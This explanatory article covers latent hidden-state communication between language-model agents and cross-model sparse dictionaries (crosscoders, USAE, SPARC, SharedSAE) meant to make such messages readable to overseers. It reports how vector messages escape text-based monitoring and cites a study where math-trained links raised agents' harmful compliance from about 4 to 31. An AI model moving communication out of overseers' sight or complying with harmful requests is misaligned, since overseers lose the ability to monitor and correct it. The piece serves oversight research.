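# Cross-Model Sparse Dictionaries for Reading Hidden-State Messages Between AI Agents

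## What does an overseer lose when agents exchange hidden states?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan, use tools and hand on results as it works through a task in steps. Multi-agent systems split a task among several agents, which normally coordinate by writing to each other in ordinary language. Over the past few years, researchers have also built systems in which agents pass along the numbers that the sender's model computes internally instead of writing. This is called latent communication. People cannot read these messages directly, but a sparse dictionary might help. It is a learned list of features that breaks a model's internal numbers down into parts with labels in plain words. A cross-model dictionary uses a single list for several models.

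### One exchange in two formats

Suppose a user asks how many square tiles, each half a metre wide, will cover a floor of three metres by four. One agent plans the solution using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and a second agent solves the problem using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. If the agents communicate in text, the planner writes something like "find the area of the floor, then divide it by the area of one tile", and this message is added to the solver's prompt. A developer looking for a bug, an automated monitor or an investigator after an incident can read the same message in the log.

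*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) connects the same pair of models without text. The planner hands over at most 80 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. A small trained network converts each vector to 2,048 numbers, the width the solver's model uses, and the system puts the results into reserved slots in the solver's prompt, in place of word vectors. The log now holds up to 163,840 decimal numbers, which affect the solver's computation but mean nothing to a human reader. Even the planner's own model could not take them as input without another conversion, because it uses vectors of 3,072 numbers.

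*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability by third parties among the benefits of a shared language, and identifies its loss as the tradeoff for a faster channel. Much of today's oversight depends on that readability. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically set one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four surfaces that overseers can inspect, namely reasoning text, communication between agents, external actions and a model's internal activations. If agents exchange vectors instead of text, overseers can still inspect their communication, but it becomes much more like internal activations, the surface for which the tools are weakest. Taylor (2026), in *Loss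 of Oversight*, observes that current systems communicate with each other in text, and judges the more advanced methods for reading internals not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

### Where the vectors come from

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the stream as just a sum of the layers' contributions. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector the model has computed at a given layer and token position.

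To write, the model uses the hidden state after the last layer to score every token in the vocabulary, then picks one. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a model that reasons about chess without words, this step discards any other plausible continuations the hidden state represented, along with any uncertainty about which was right. The next step starts from the chosen token.

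The model also combines information across token positions. In each layer it computes a key and a value for every position. To process a later position, it compares that position with the keys and takes in a weighted mix of the values. It stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Liu (2026) distinguishes two phases of cache growth in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen representative works on latent communication. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, and during decoding it adds one token at a time. An agent that receives another agent's KV cache can continue as though it had read the other's context itself. The payload is large because it grows with the context length and the number of layers.

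A latent message consists of hidden states, a KV cache, or vectors computed from them. Agents that run on different models also need a link, a trained mapping that turns the sender's internal states into input the receiver can use. Huzaifa and colleagues link the two small models above with a two-layer network that has a direct linear path alongside it. The link has 27.3 million adjustable parameters, while each agent has about three billion. The agents' parameters stay frozen while training adjusts the link to make the receiver more likely to produce the correct answer.

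Even within one model, output vectors do not necessarily match input vectors. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B's input and output vectors for the same token and found an average cosine similarity of 0.004, so the two are nearly perpendicular on average. The standard correction, a single matrix computed from the model's own weights, left a relative error of 0.919, so it barely recovered the input vectors.

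### Why coordinates do not line up

An overseer can't learn much by comparing coordinate 17 of a Llama state with coordinate 17 of a Qwen state. The models may have different widths, but the larger obstacle is that a coordinate has no fixed meaning. Suppose we rotate every vector x in a model's residual stream to Rx, change each matrix W that reads from the stream to WR⁻¹, and rotate everything the layers write in the same way. Each layer then computes WR⁻¹Rx, which equals Wx, as before. Leaving aside some details of normalisation, the model behaves identically, but nearly every coordinate of every hidden state has a new value. Two training runs could produce two such versions, and an overseer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

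Real models depart somewhat from this picture. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do carry special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. That may make particular coordinates interesting inside one model, but it gives no reason to expect the same coordinate to matter in the same way in another. Liu warns engineers that even arrays of identical shape may encode incompatible features.

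### Features, and how a sparse autoencoder finds them

The usual alternative is to look for meaning in directions in the hidden-state space. This approach treats a hidden state as a sum of features, each with a direction and a strength, which is how far the state extends in that direction. One direction might represent text about measurement, and another an imminent refusal.

A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis is one explanation of how they fit. Perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other, but a space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 of them. Many more directions fit if some interference is acceptable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It gives an example of five features in a plane, with their directions spaced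 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the combined vector onto the first gives about 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour adds the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. This error is tolerable when few features are active at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn this arrangement on their own. In the set-up, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes it, a matrix W compresses a vector f of M features into N dimensions, x = Wf, with N smaller than M. The network must then recover f as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When features were active most of the time, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. It represented more features when they were rarely active, but at oblique angles, so the features interfered with one another.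 That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis, though a productive one.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are built on the assumption that this hypothesis is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the rationale that a dense activation may be a sparse combination of many more meaningful directions than the model has dimensions. An SAE is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Ex + b). For a state of 2,048 numbers, the list might have 30,000 entries. The decoder then rebuilds the state as x̂ = Df + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction is therefore the constant c plus the sum of each active feature's direction multiplied by its strength. Training on many hidden states minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, together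 with a penalty on active features or a hard cap on their number. Keeping the number of active features low makes the result useful to a person, who can go through a few dozen entries but not 30,000 slightly active ones.

After training, the features have numbers but no labels. To label one, a researcher (or, more often, another language model) collects the passages where the feature was strongest, looks for what they have in common and writes a short description. A careful labeller then checks whether the description predicts the feature's strength on passages that weren't used to write it. Even then, the label is still a hypothesis based on a sample of text.

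Two further tools recur whenever researchers judge a dictionary. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much of the variation in the hidden states survives reconstruction:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average hidden state, and the sums are over a test set. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always returned the average would score 0. A score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the variance is missing. The measure treats all variation alike, whether or not the model's behaviour depends on it. Steering tests how a feature affects behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it runs and observes how the output changes. If adding a feature labelled "refusal" makes the model decline harmless requests, that is causal evidence for the label, which matching passages alone cannot provide.

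### Why developers would give up text

Text is slow because the sender has to produce its message one token at a time and the receiver has to process the same tokens again. According to Liu's survey, a latent message is faster overall only if the time it saves exceeds the time needed to set up the transfer and to move, convert and insert the data. This is easy to achieve on one machine but may not be with a large KV cache and a slow network.

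The reported gains are still substantial. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, merged one model's activations into another's halfway through the second model's computation, and improved on text by up to 27% with less than a quarter of the compute. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, compressed messages to as few as eight vectors and cut communication time by a factor of up to 24.

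The other motive for exchanging hidden states is that text loses information. A written plan sets out one line of thought and drops the alternatives, and many of its words serve fluency more than the task. Du and colleagues tested the idea on Alfworld, a text game of household chores, with a Llama model acting on plans from a Qwen model. Given the plans as hidden states, the Llama model completed 70.95% of tasks of a familiar kind. It completed 62.86% with plans sent as text, though in that comparison the sender was also a Llama model. The advantage was smaller over a Llama model fine-tuned on full written plans, which reached 69.35%. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the equivalent text-trained baseline beat the latent method overall, 38.35% to 36.88%.

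Liu compares about 15 bits for a token with about 40,000 bits for a hidden state, a comparison that recurs often in this literature. The first figure comes from the vocabulary size, since choosing one of 32,768 (2¹⁵) tokens conveys at most 15 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) shows how a figure like the second arises. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times the figure for a token.

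The figure of 40,000 bits per vector is a storage size. To use all of it, a sender would have to set every bit of every number independently, and the receiver would have to respond differently to each setting. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for a vector's capacity, d·log₂B bits, where d is the number of effective coordinates and B is the number of distinguishable values in each. With 100 effective coordinates and four distinguishable values, the capacity would be 200 bits, the equivalent of thirteen or fourteen tokens. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on quantities that the storage format does not reveal. Even this formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. The success of eight-vector messages also suggests that longer ones contain a good deal of repetition. A latent message therefore probably holds far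 less than 40,000 bits of content per vector, but it still has ample room for content that an overseer could miss.

Information that survives the transfer does not necessarily help, either. In earlier comparisons, the multi-agent systems also had role instructions and extra context that the single models lacked. Yang and colleagues held those constant and added only latent messages between agents running on the same model. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 79.16% to 72.92% with Qwen3-4B and from 81.64% to 64.20% with Qwen3-8B, while text messages in the same arrangement raised both averages slightly. For the larger model, most of the loss disappeared when they removed the ill-fitting conversion matrix. The result covers only one training-free method, and trained links may well do better. Still, it weakens the assumption that developers will switch to latent messages because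 richer vectors must improve teamwork, and leaves savings in time and tokens as the firmer motive.

### What a harmless link can change

Huzaifa and colleagues tested whether replacing text with trained links affects safety when nobody intends any harm. They built three arrangements of small models: the planner and solver described above, a chain of three agents, and a mixture in which two expert agents report to a summariser. They ran each arrangement with text messages and then with links, keeping the models and roles the same. They froze every agent and trained the links only on 1,904 examples of mathematical reasoning. Then they gave each system harmful requests from four standard test sets and scored how far its final answers complied, from 0 to 100.

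| Arrangement | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, links | Tokens, text → links | Seconds, text → links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents (Llama 3B → Qwen 3B) | 4.4 | 31.1 | 729 → 511 | 2.65 → 1.96 |
| Chain (Gemma 1B → Llama 1B → Qwen 1.7B) | 3.2 | 31.7 | 1,042 → 501 | 2.30 → 1.84 |
| Mixture (Qwen 1.5B and 1.7B → Qwen 8B) | 12.5 | 20.8 | 1,123 → 532 | 8.44 → 3.34 |

The links saved tokens and time in all three arrangements, and accuracy on two math and science benchmarks rose in five of six comparisons. A developer who looked only at those figures would have adopted the links.

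The loss occurs at the start of the reply, where the trained link makes the receiver less likely to refuse a harmful request. With text messages, the receiver opened with a refusal with probability 0.84, about the same as when it worked alone. The probability was 0.29 with the trained link and 0.94 with an untrained one, so the drop comes from the training, not from the presence of unfamiliar vectors in the prompt. The receiver could still refuse. When Huzaifa and colleagues forced its reply to begin with five tokens of refusal, compliance dropped from 31.1 to 0. They suggest that training on mathematics rewards doing the task but never declining it, so the link learns to produce inputs that push the receiver towards answering.

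These results come from models with one to eight billion parameters, far below the current frontier, and links trained on more than mathematics might behave differently. The training method also matters a great deal. When the same researchers trained links on harmless mathematics by reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers instead of imitating reference answers word by word, the harmful compliance scores were 7.9, 19.6 and 5.7. The last is lower than the mixture's score with text. Latent messages therefore don't always weaken refusals, but ordinary imitation training, applied with good intentions, did so in all three systems.

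An overseer would have had trouble noticing this. Auditing each agent separately would have shown two models that refused as they always did, and searching the link's training data would have turned up only mathematics. Tests of the whole system do reveal the problem in its final answers, if someone thinks to run them. Whatever made the receiver more likely to comply was in the vectors, whereas the overseer could have read sentences in a text log. Huzaifa and colleagues found the effect by measuring the receiver's replies, and they leave open what information a link encodes that lets it shift behaviour this far.

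A labelled dictionary might be a first step. If the overseer could break the planner's states before the link and the solver's states after it into named features, comparing them might reveal a missing or weakened feature for refusal. But an ordinary SAE describes only one model, so a system with five models would need five dictionaries. Each would have its own numbering, labels and way of dividing up concepts, and the overseer would have to work out which entries correspond. A variant called the crosscoder learns one list of features for several models together. Could one such dictionary, labelled once, help the overseer read every agent in the system?

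## How does a crosscoder learn one dictionary for several models?

Matching features between separately trained SAEs is unreliable because training is partly random. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and paired each feature with its closest counterpart. The median correlation between paired features was 0.77, and it was only about 0.45 for SAEs of different models.

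A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training on all the models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024), an Anthropic research note they described as preliminary. They used it first to follow features through the layers of one model and then, with the same equations, to compare two models.

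### From two hidden states to one list of strengths

Take two models, A and B, reading the same text. At a given position, A has the hidden state xᴬ and B has xᴮ. The two may differ in width, like the 3,072 and 2,048 numbers of the Llama planner and the Qwen solver. Each model has its own encoder matrix, Eᴬ or Eᴮ, which turns its state into a list with one number per feature. Both lists have the same length and order, so the crosscoder can add them together, add a shared constant b and apply the same ReLU step as an SAE:

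f = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + b)

This gives one list of feature strengths for both models. Two decoders then rebuild the two states from it:

x̂ᴬ = Dᴬf + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Dᴮf + cᴮ

Column i of Dᴬ is the direction of feature i in model A, written dᵢᴬ, and column i of Dᴮ is its direction in model B. The two directions can differ, but the feature's strength is the same in both models. Apart from the sparsity penalty, the crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on a single vector made by stacking xᴬ on top of xᴮ.

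A small example has two features, a model A with two numbers per state and a model B with three.

| | Direction in A | Direction in B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

Without the constants, A's decoder gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), and B's decoder gives 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0). Feature 1 lies along the first coordinate in A and the second in B. Comparing coordinates would not reveal the match, because the two directions share only the feature's index and strength.

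The encoders have to calculate the feature strengths from the two states. Only A's state carries information about feature 2, whose strength is 1.25 times A's second number. Feature 1 is present in both states, so one workable solution takes half of the estimate from each: ½ × (2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) + ½ × 2 = 2. Without B's state, the same sum would be only 1, so encoding with one model present is a separate problem.

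Each additional model needs only its own encoder and decoder. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied the same equations to three snapshots of a single model from different stages of its training. Sharing a dictionary reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of parameters. The four-model dictionary that Ognev and colleagues built, a variant of the crosscoder, has 478.4 million parameters, which equals the total for four separate SAEs of the same size.

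### Why the penalty adds up lengths

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise this loss, averaged over many positions:

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its directions' lengths. The researcher sets λ, and a larger value leaves fewer features active. In the example, feature 1 contributes 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 and feature 2 contributes 1 × (1 + 0) = 1, so the penalty is 5λ.

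The penalty includes the lengths because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

A feature can belong to a single model because the penalty adds its two lengths instead of measuring both directions together as one long vector. Suppose a feature has length 1 in A. Giving it a small length t in B raises the summed penalty, per unit of strength, from 1 to 1 + t. The penalty grows at the same rate from the first bit of length in B, so a feature that hardly reduces B's error does best with no direction there. The joint length would be √(1 + t²). At t = 0.1, this adds about 0.005 to the penalty, while the sum adds 0.1. Almost any benefit to B would outweigh such a small increase, so nearly every feature would end up with some direction in both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues,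 in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, confirm that the joint version does not produce model-specific features. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the joint version does achieve a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features, so it may suit projects that don't need to tell shared and specific features apart.

The summed penalty allows model-specific features but doesn't favour them. A feature used by both models incurs twice the penalty but also removes twice the error, so, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, its net benefit is double that of a feature used by one. In practice, the dictionary is too small to hold everything the models represent, so training prioritises the features they share.

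This assumes that the models' activations are of similar size. If A's were ten times as large as B's, the same relative error would count a hundred times as much in A, and the dictionary would mostly describe A. In the four small models that Ognev and colleagues used, typical activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. When they used the raw strengths from all four models to choose which features to keep, Google's Gemma had 93% of the influence on the choice.

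Researchers therefore rescale the activations first. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply a crosscoder to models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, they rescaled the activations so that both models had the same median length. They also ignored any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Some Qwen activations were ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token.

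### The relative decoder norm

Since a feature has a separate length in each model, the lengths indicate which model it helps to reconstruct. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, which is one model's share of the total:

Rᵢᴬ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

In the example, feature 1 has a relative norm for A of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so it is shared. Feature 2 has a relative norm of 1 / (1 + 0) = 1, so it is specific to A. A feature specific to B would have a relative norm of 0.

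Lindsey and colleagues computed this measure for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Their crosscoder had a million features and read the middle layer of each model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1, although nothing in the training had specified three kinds of feature. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, so about 99% were shared. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand did not, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these are concepts the chat model uses in a new way. Comparing directions is possible here because a fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base model, but it would be meaningless for Llama and Qwen, which do not share coordinates.

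An open replication soon followed on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Its crosscoder, which had 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, produced the same three groups, though less symmetrically. About 60 features were specific to the base model and 225 to the chat model, together less than 2% of the total. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version became the standard use of crosscoders for the next year or so.

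Counts from different papers are not always comparable, because papers choose their own cut-offs and sometimes use different formulas. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two directions' lengths by the longer length, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their measure agrees with the relative decoder norm at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. If a feature's direction is five times as long in the chat model as in the base model, its relative decoder norm is 0.83, but Minder and colleagues' formula gives 0.9, which is just enough for their chat-only group. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a relative norm above 0.95, so the same feature would not meet their cut-off.

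The relative norm also depends on how researchers trained the dictionary. The penalty can shrink a direction that one model uses, which makes a shared feature look specific to the other model. In dictionaries that fix every direction at length 1, like that of Ognev and colleagues, the relative norm is 0.5 for every feature, so it can't distinguish shared features from model-specific ones.

### Fixing the number of active features instead

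The original penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose a single model has a single feature, whose direction has length 1 and whose true strength is s. The value of f that minimises (s − f)² + λf is s − λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers every strength by λ/2, and any feature weaker than that disappears. Raising λ to get a shorter list makes the distortion worse.

TopK replaces the penalty with a limit. For each token, it keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, which leaves training to reduce the reconstruction error. The drawback is that a comma gets as many features as the key word of a paragraph. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest strengths, so the number of features can vary between tokens.

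Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with feature strengths 9, 7, 6 and 1 and the other with 5, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 5 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, 9, 7, 6 and 5, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80 per token. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did with the same average number of features. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people found the features as easy to interpret.

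If BatchTopK were still used after training, the reading of one token would depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would be unacceptable in an audit. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch limit with a fixed threshold after training. They estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest strength kept in each of several batches.

In a crosscoder, a feature's strength means little without the lengths of its directions, so Minder and colleagues instead rank features by strength multiplied by the summed lengths, the same quantity the original penalty adds up. In the two-feature example, feature 1 scores 4 and feature 2 scores 1, so a limit of one feature would keep feature 1. The loss no longer penalizes length directly, so a direction is less likely to shrink to zero while it is still useful. As a result, Minder and colleagues found far fewer false model-specific features.

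Limits of this kind are now common. Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK with an average of 200 active features out of 131,072. They began training with a limit of 1,000 and tightened it over the first 5,000 steps to give features time to form. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a crosscoder for base and aligned models with a shared TopK limit of 400. *fmxcoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK with 64 features to compare eight layers of one model.

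A hard limit can also leave some features unused. A feature that is never selected has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it. Researchers call such features dead. The standard remedy is a small additional loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With this remedy, 5.6% of the features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder were dead, meaning inactive for ten million tokens in a row.

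### Pairing models that split text differently

"The same position" is easy to define for a base model and its chat version because they normally use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tenth token for one is also the tenth for the other. Llama and Qwen have different tokenizers, so the same position number soon corresponds to different parts of the text.

Jiralerspong and Bricken pair hidden states from two models by matching text instead of token positions. Their algorithm goes through both token sequences from left to right. If the next token decodes to the same text in both models, the two hidden states form a pair. If not, the algorithm opens a window on each sequence and repeatedly adds a token to the window with the shorter text until both windows decode to the same string. It then pairs the hidden states at the last token of each window.

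The sentence "The 1989 treaty failed" illustrates the procedure. The split of "1989" is Jiralerspong and Bricken's example, and the split of "treaty" is invented.

| Text | Tokens in A | Tokens in B | Paired hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The | The | "The" with "The" |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198 + 9 | "1989" with "9" |
| treaty | tre + aty | treat + y | "aty" with "y" |
| failed | failed | failed | "failed" with "failed" |

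For the year, the algorithm compares "1989" with "198", adds a token to B's window and finds a match. For "treaty", it first compares "tre" with "treat" and extends A's window to "treaty". B's text is now shorter, so it extends B's window too, and both decode to "treaty". Five tokens in A and six in B produce four pairs.

The last token is the natural choice because a hidden state can reflect only the text up to its own position. B's state at "198" can't reflect the final digit, whereas A's state at "1989" may reflect the whole year. By the last token of each window, both models have processed the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last state summarises the whole window, but they don't test this separately.

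Alignment rarely fails on ordinary text. Jiralerspong and Bricken aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each of their two pairs of models. Most of the 17 failures were in chat-formatted text, and most involved special characters such as curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing lines in code output. Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four models and capped each window at 16 tokens. Of four million windows, 93% contained a single token in every model. The cap stopped the alignment in nine of about 11,500 chunks of text. Seven of those contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and two contained 17-digit strings, which some tokenizers split into single digits.

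Even with high success rates, some hidden states never get into the training data. The algorithm drops the states inside a window, such as those at "198" and "tre", and it skips special tokens. Skipping special tokens may be a real loss, because a dictionary built from aligned text could easily miss features that are active mainly on them. When Minder and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where one speaker's turn ends and another's begins.

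### What the method assumes

Training a crosscoder requires choosing which layers of each model to compare. The middle layer is a safe choice for a model and its fine-tuned version. For models with different architectures, Lindsey and colleagues warn that the corresponding layers may be unknown, and suggest training on several layers of each model. They tried this with ten evenly spaced layers from three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three tended to share features, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger ones. Two layers at the same relative depth may therefore hold different kinds of features. Ognev and colleagues read their models at about 85% of their depth, which they say they fixed once and did not tune. An earlier run at middle depth gave different results for reconstructing one model from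 another.

The method also assumes that features are roughly linear. Like an SAE, a crosscoder can capture a concept whose direction bends or changes with context only by splitting it into several features. Because the crosscoder uses one strength for both models, a shared concept must also rise and fall in proportion in each. Suppose that between two texts, a concept's strength goes from 1 to 2 in model A but from 1 to 4 in model B. No single pair of strengths fits both models, whatever the lengths of the directions, so the crosscoder would have to accept some error or use extra features.

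Finally, training requires text that can be run through every model. Web pages and chat logs supply plenty for building the dictionary, but the requirement becomes an obstacle when the overseer wants to read a latent message. The planner's 80 vectors replace a written plan, so there may be no text to run through a second model and thus no second hidden state to add to the sum.

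## Can the dictionary read each model alone, and do its labels carry over?

A standard crosscoder can miss a feature when an overseer has only the sender's hidden state. Suppose a feature stands for text about measurement, and a planner's state and a solver's state each add 1.0 to its strength when the topic comes up. The feature's learned constant is −1.5, which keeps it inactive when the evidence is weak. With both states, the strength is ReLU(1.0 + 1.0 − 1.5) = 0.5. With the planner's state alone, it is ReLU(1.0 − 1.5) = 0, so the overseer doesn't detect measurement even though the planner's state is the same.

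Doubling the planner's contribution would fix this example only because the two contributions are equal. If the planner added 0.6 and the solver 1.4, the crosscoder would still give 0.5 with both present, but doubling the planner's 0.6 would give only 1.2, leaving the feature inactive. If the planner added 1.4 and the solver 0.6, doubling would give a feature strength of 1.3, more than twice the correct 0.5. Jiralerspong and Bricken average the contributions instead of adding them, but a missing state distorts an average in the same way.

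Needing activations from both models is rarely a problem for people who use crosscoders to compare models, as Minder and colleagues did with a base model and its chat version, because they can run the same text through both. But an overseer reading one agent's messages needs solo encoding, which means computing feature strengths from one model's activations alone.

### Who selects the active features

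*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduces USAE, a method that trains a dictionary from the start to read each model alone. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all models share one list of features. Each training step picks one model at random, computes the strength of each feature from that model's states alone, and has every decoder rebuild its own model's states from those strengths.

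In a test on three image models with a dictionary of 6,144 features, a list computed from one model could partly reconstruct the hidden states of the other two, so the features carried shared content. But training does not compare the lists that two encoders produce for the same image, and the lists often differed. Only about 27% to 34% of the feature activations in one model coincided with activations of the same feature in both of the others. For the hundred or so most important features, the share was 50% to 80%.

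*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes the same features active in every model. Each model's encoder scores every feature, and SPARC adds up the raw scores across models and activates the k features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own strengths for those features, since two models may need different magnitudes to represent the same thing. An extra loss trains each model's strengths to reconstruct the other models' states as well as its own.

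SPARC tested whether a feature meant the same thing in every model by comparing the labels of the 50 test images that activated it most in each one. The average overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.22 for USAE. When each model selected its own features but the extra loss was kept, the overlap fell to 0.26. Most of SPARC's agreement therefore depends on the shared selection of features, which an overseer with one message can't compute because it requires every model's state.

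SharedSAE, the four-model dictionary from Ognev and colleagues, combines the two ideas. Each model m has an encoder that turns its state into a list of strengths:

aₘ = ReLU(Eₘxₘ + bₘ)

For each training example, one of two rules then chooses the set I of k active features, with equal probability:

I = TopKₖ(Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖)

I = TopKₖ(aᵤ), where u is one model chosen at random

The first rule uses all the models together to select the active features. Dividing each list by its length gives every model the same weight, however large its activations are. The second rule uses a single model to select the features for all of them, which prepares the encoders to be used alone. Under both rules, the division affects only which features become active, and the decoders receive the original strengths.

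An example with two models, three features and k = 2 shows why the division matters.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Length of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths in model A | 600 | 300 | 200 | 700 |
| Strengths in model B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum of raw strengths | 602 | 303 | 206 | |
| Sum after dividing by length | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.14 | |

The raw sum selects features 1 and 2, the two strongest in A, and B has no influence. After the division, the sum selects feature 1, the strongest in A, and feature 3, the strongest in B. For these two features, A keeps its strengths of 600 and 200, and B keeps 2 and 6.

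The loss has to make these strengths comparable. Besides rebuilding its own model's state, each list must rebuild every other model's:

L = (1/N) Σₘ e(xₘ, x̂ₘ) + (1/N(N−1)) Σₘ≠ₙ e(xₙ, x̂ₘ→ₙ) + (1/32) L_dead

Here N is the number of models, and e is the squared error divided by the squared length of the state being rebuilt. The last term is the usual remedy for dead features. The reconstruction x̂ₘ→ₙ is made by multiplying model m's strengths by the length of n's list divided by the length of m's, then passing the result through model n's decoder. In the example, the ratio from A to B is 7/700 = 0.01, so B's decoder receives 6 and 2 where B's own strengths are 2 and 6. The resulting error pushes the two encoders towards the same proportions. Computing the ratio requires B's state, but the ratio is used only to rebuild B, so A can still be read alone.

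Ognev and colleagues removed these components one at a time in a smaller, earlier run. Gemma's FVE in solo use was 0.727 with the random single-model selection and 0.155 without it. Removing the cross-reconstruction term hardly changed each model's reconstruction of itself, but one model's list could no longer rebuild another's state (the average FVE dropped from 0.602 to 0.042). A good score on each model separately therefore doesn't show that the strengths are comparable across models.

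### How much solo encoding costs

The main test used four base models from different developers (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B), each with one to two billion parameters. Ognev and colleagues gave SharedSAE 32,768 features, with 128 active at a time, and trained it on 3.9 million aligned positions of English educational web text. They trained the rival methods on the same data, along with a separate SAE for each model as a benchmark.

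Along with FVE, they measured how a model's predictions change when its hidden state is replaced by the reconstruction. One measure, the recovered share, is based on cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next. Replacing every state with the average state raises cross-entropy a great deal, and the recovered share is the fraction of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it did with its original state. The other measure, KL divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the replacement, and is 0 if they are identical.

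| Dictionary | Mean FVE | FVE on Gemma | Cross-entropy recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.963 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE, solo | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.957 | 0.330 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.925 | 0.515 |
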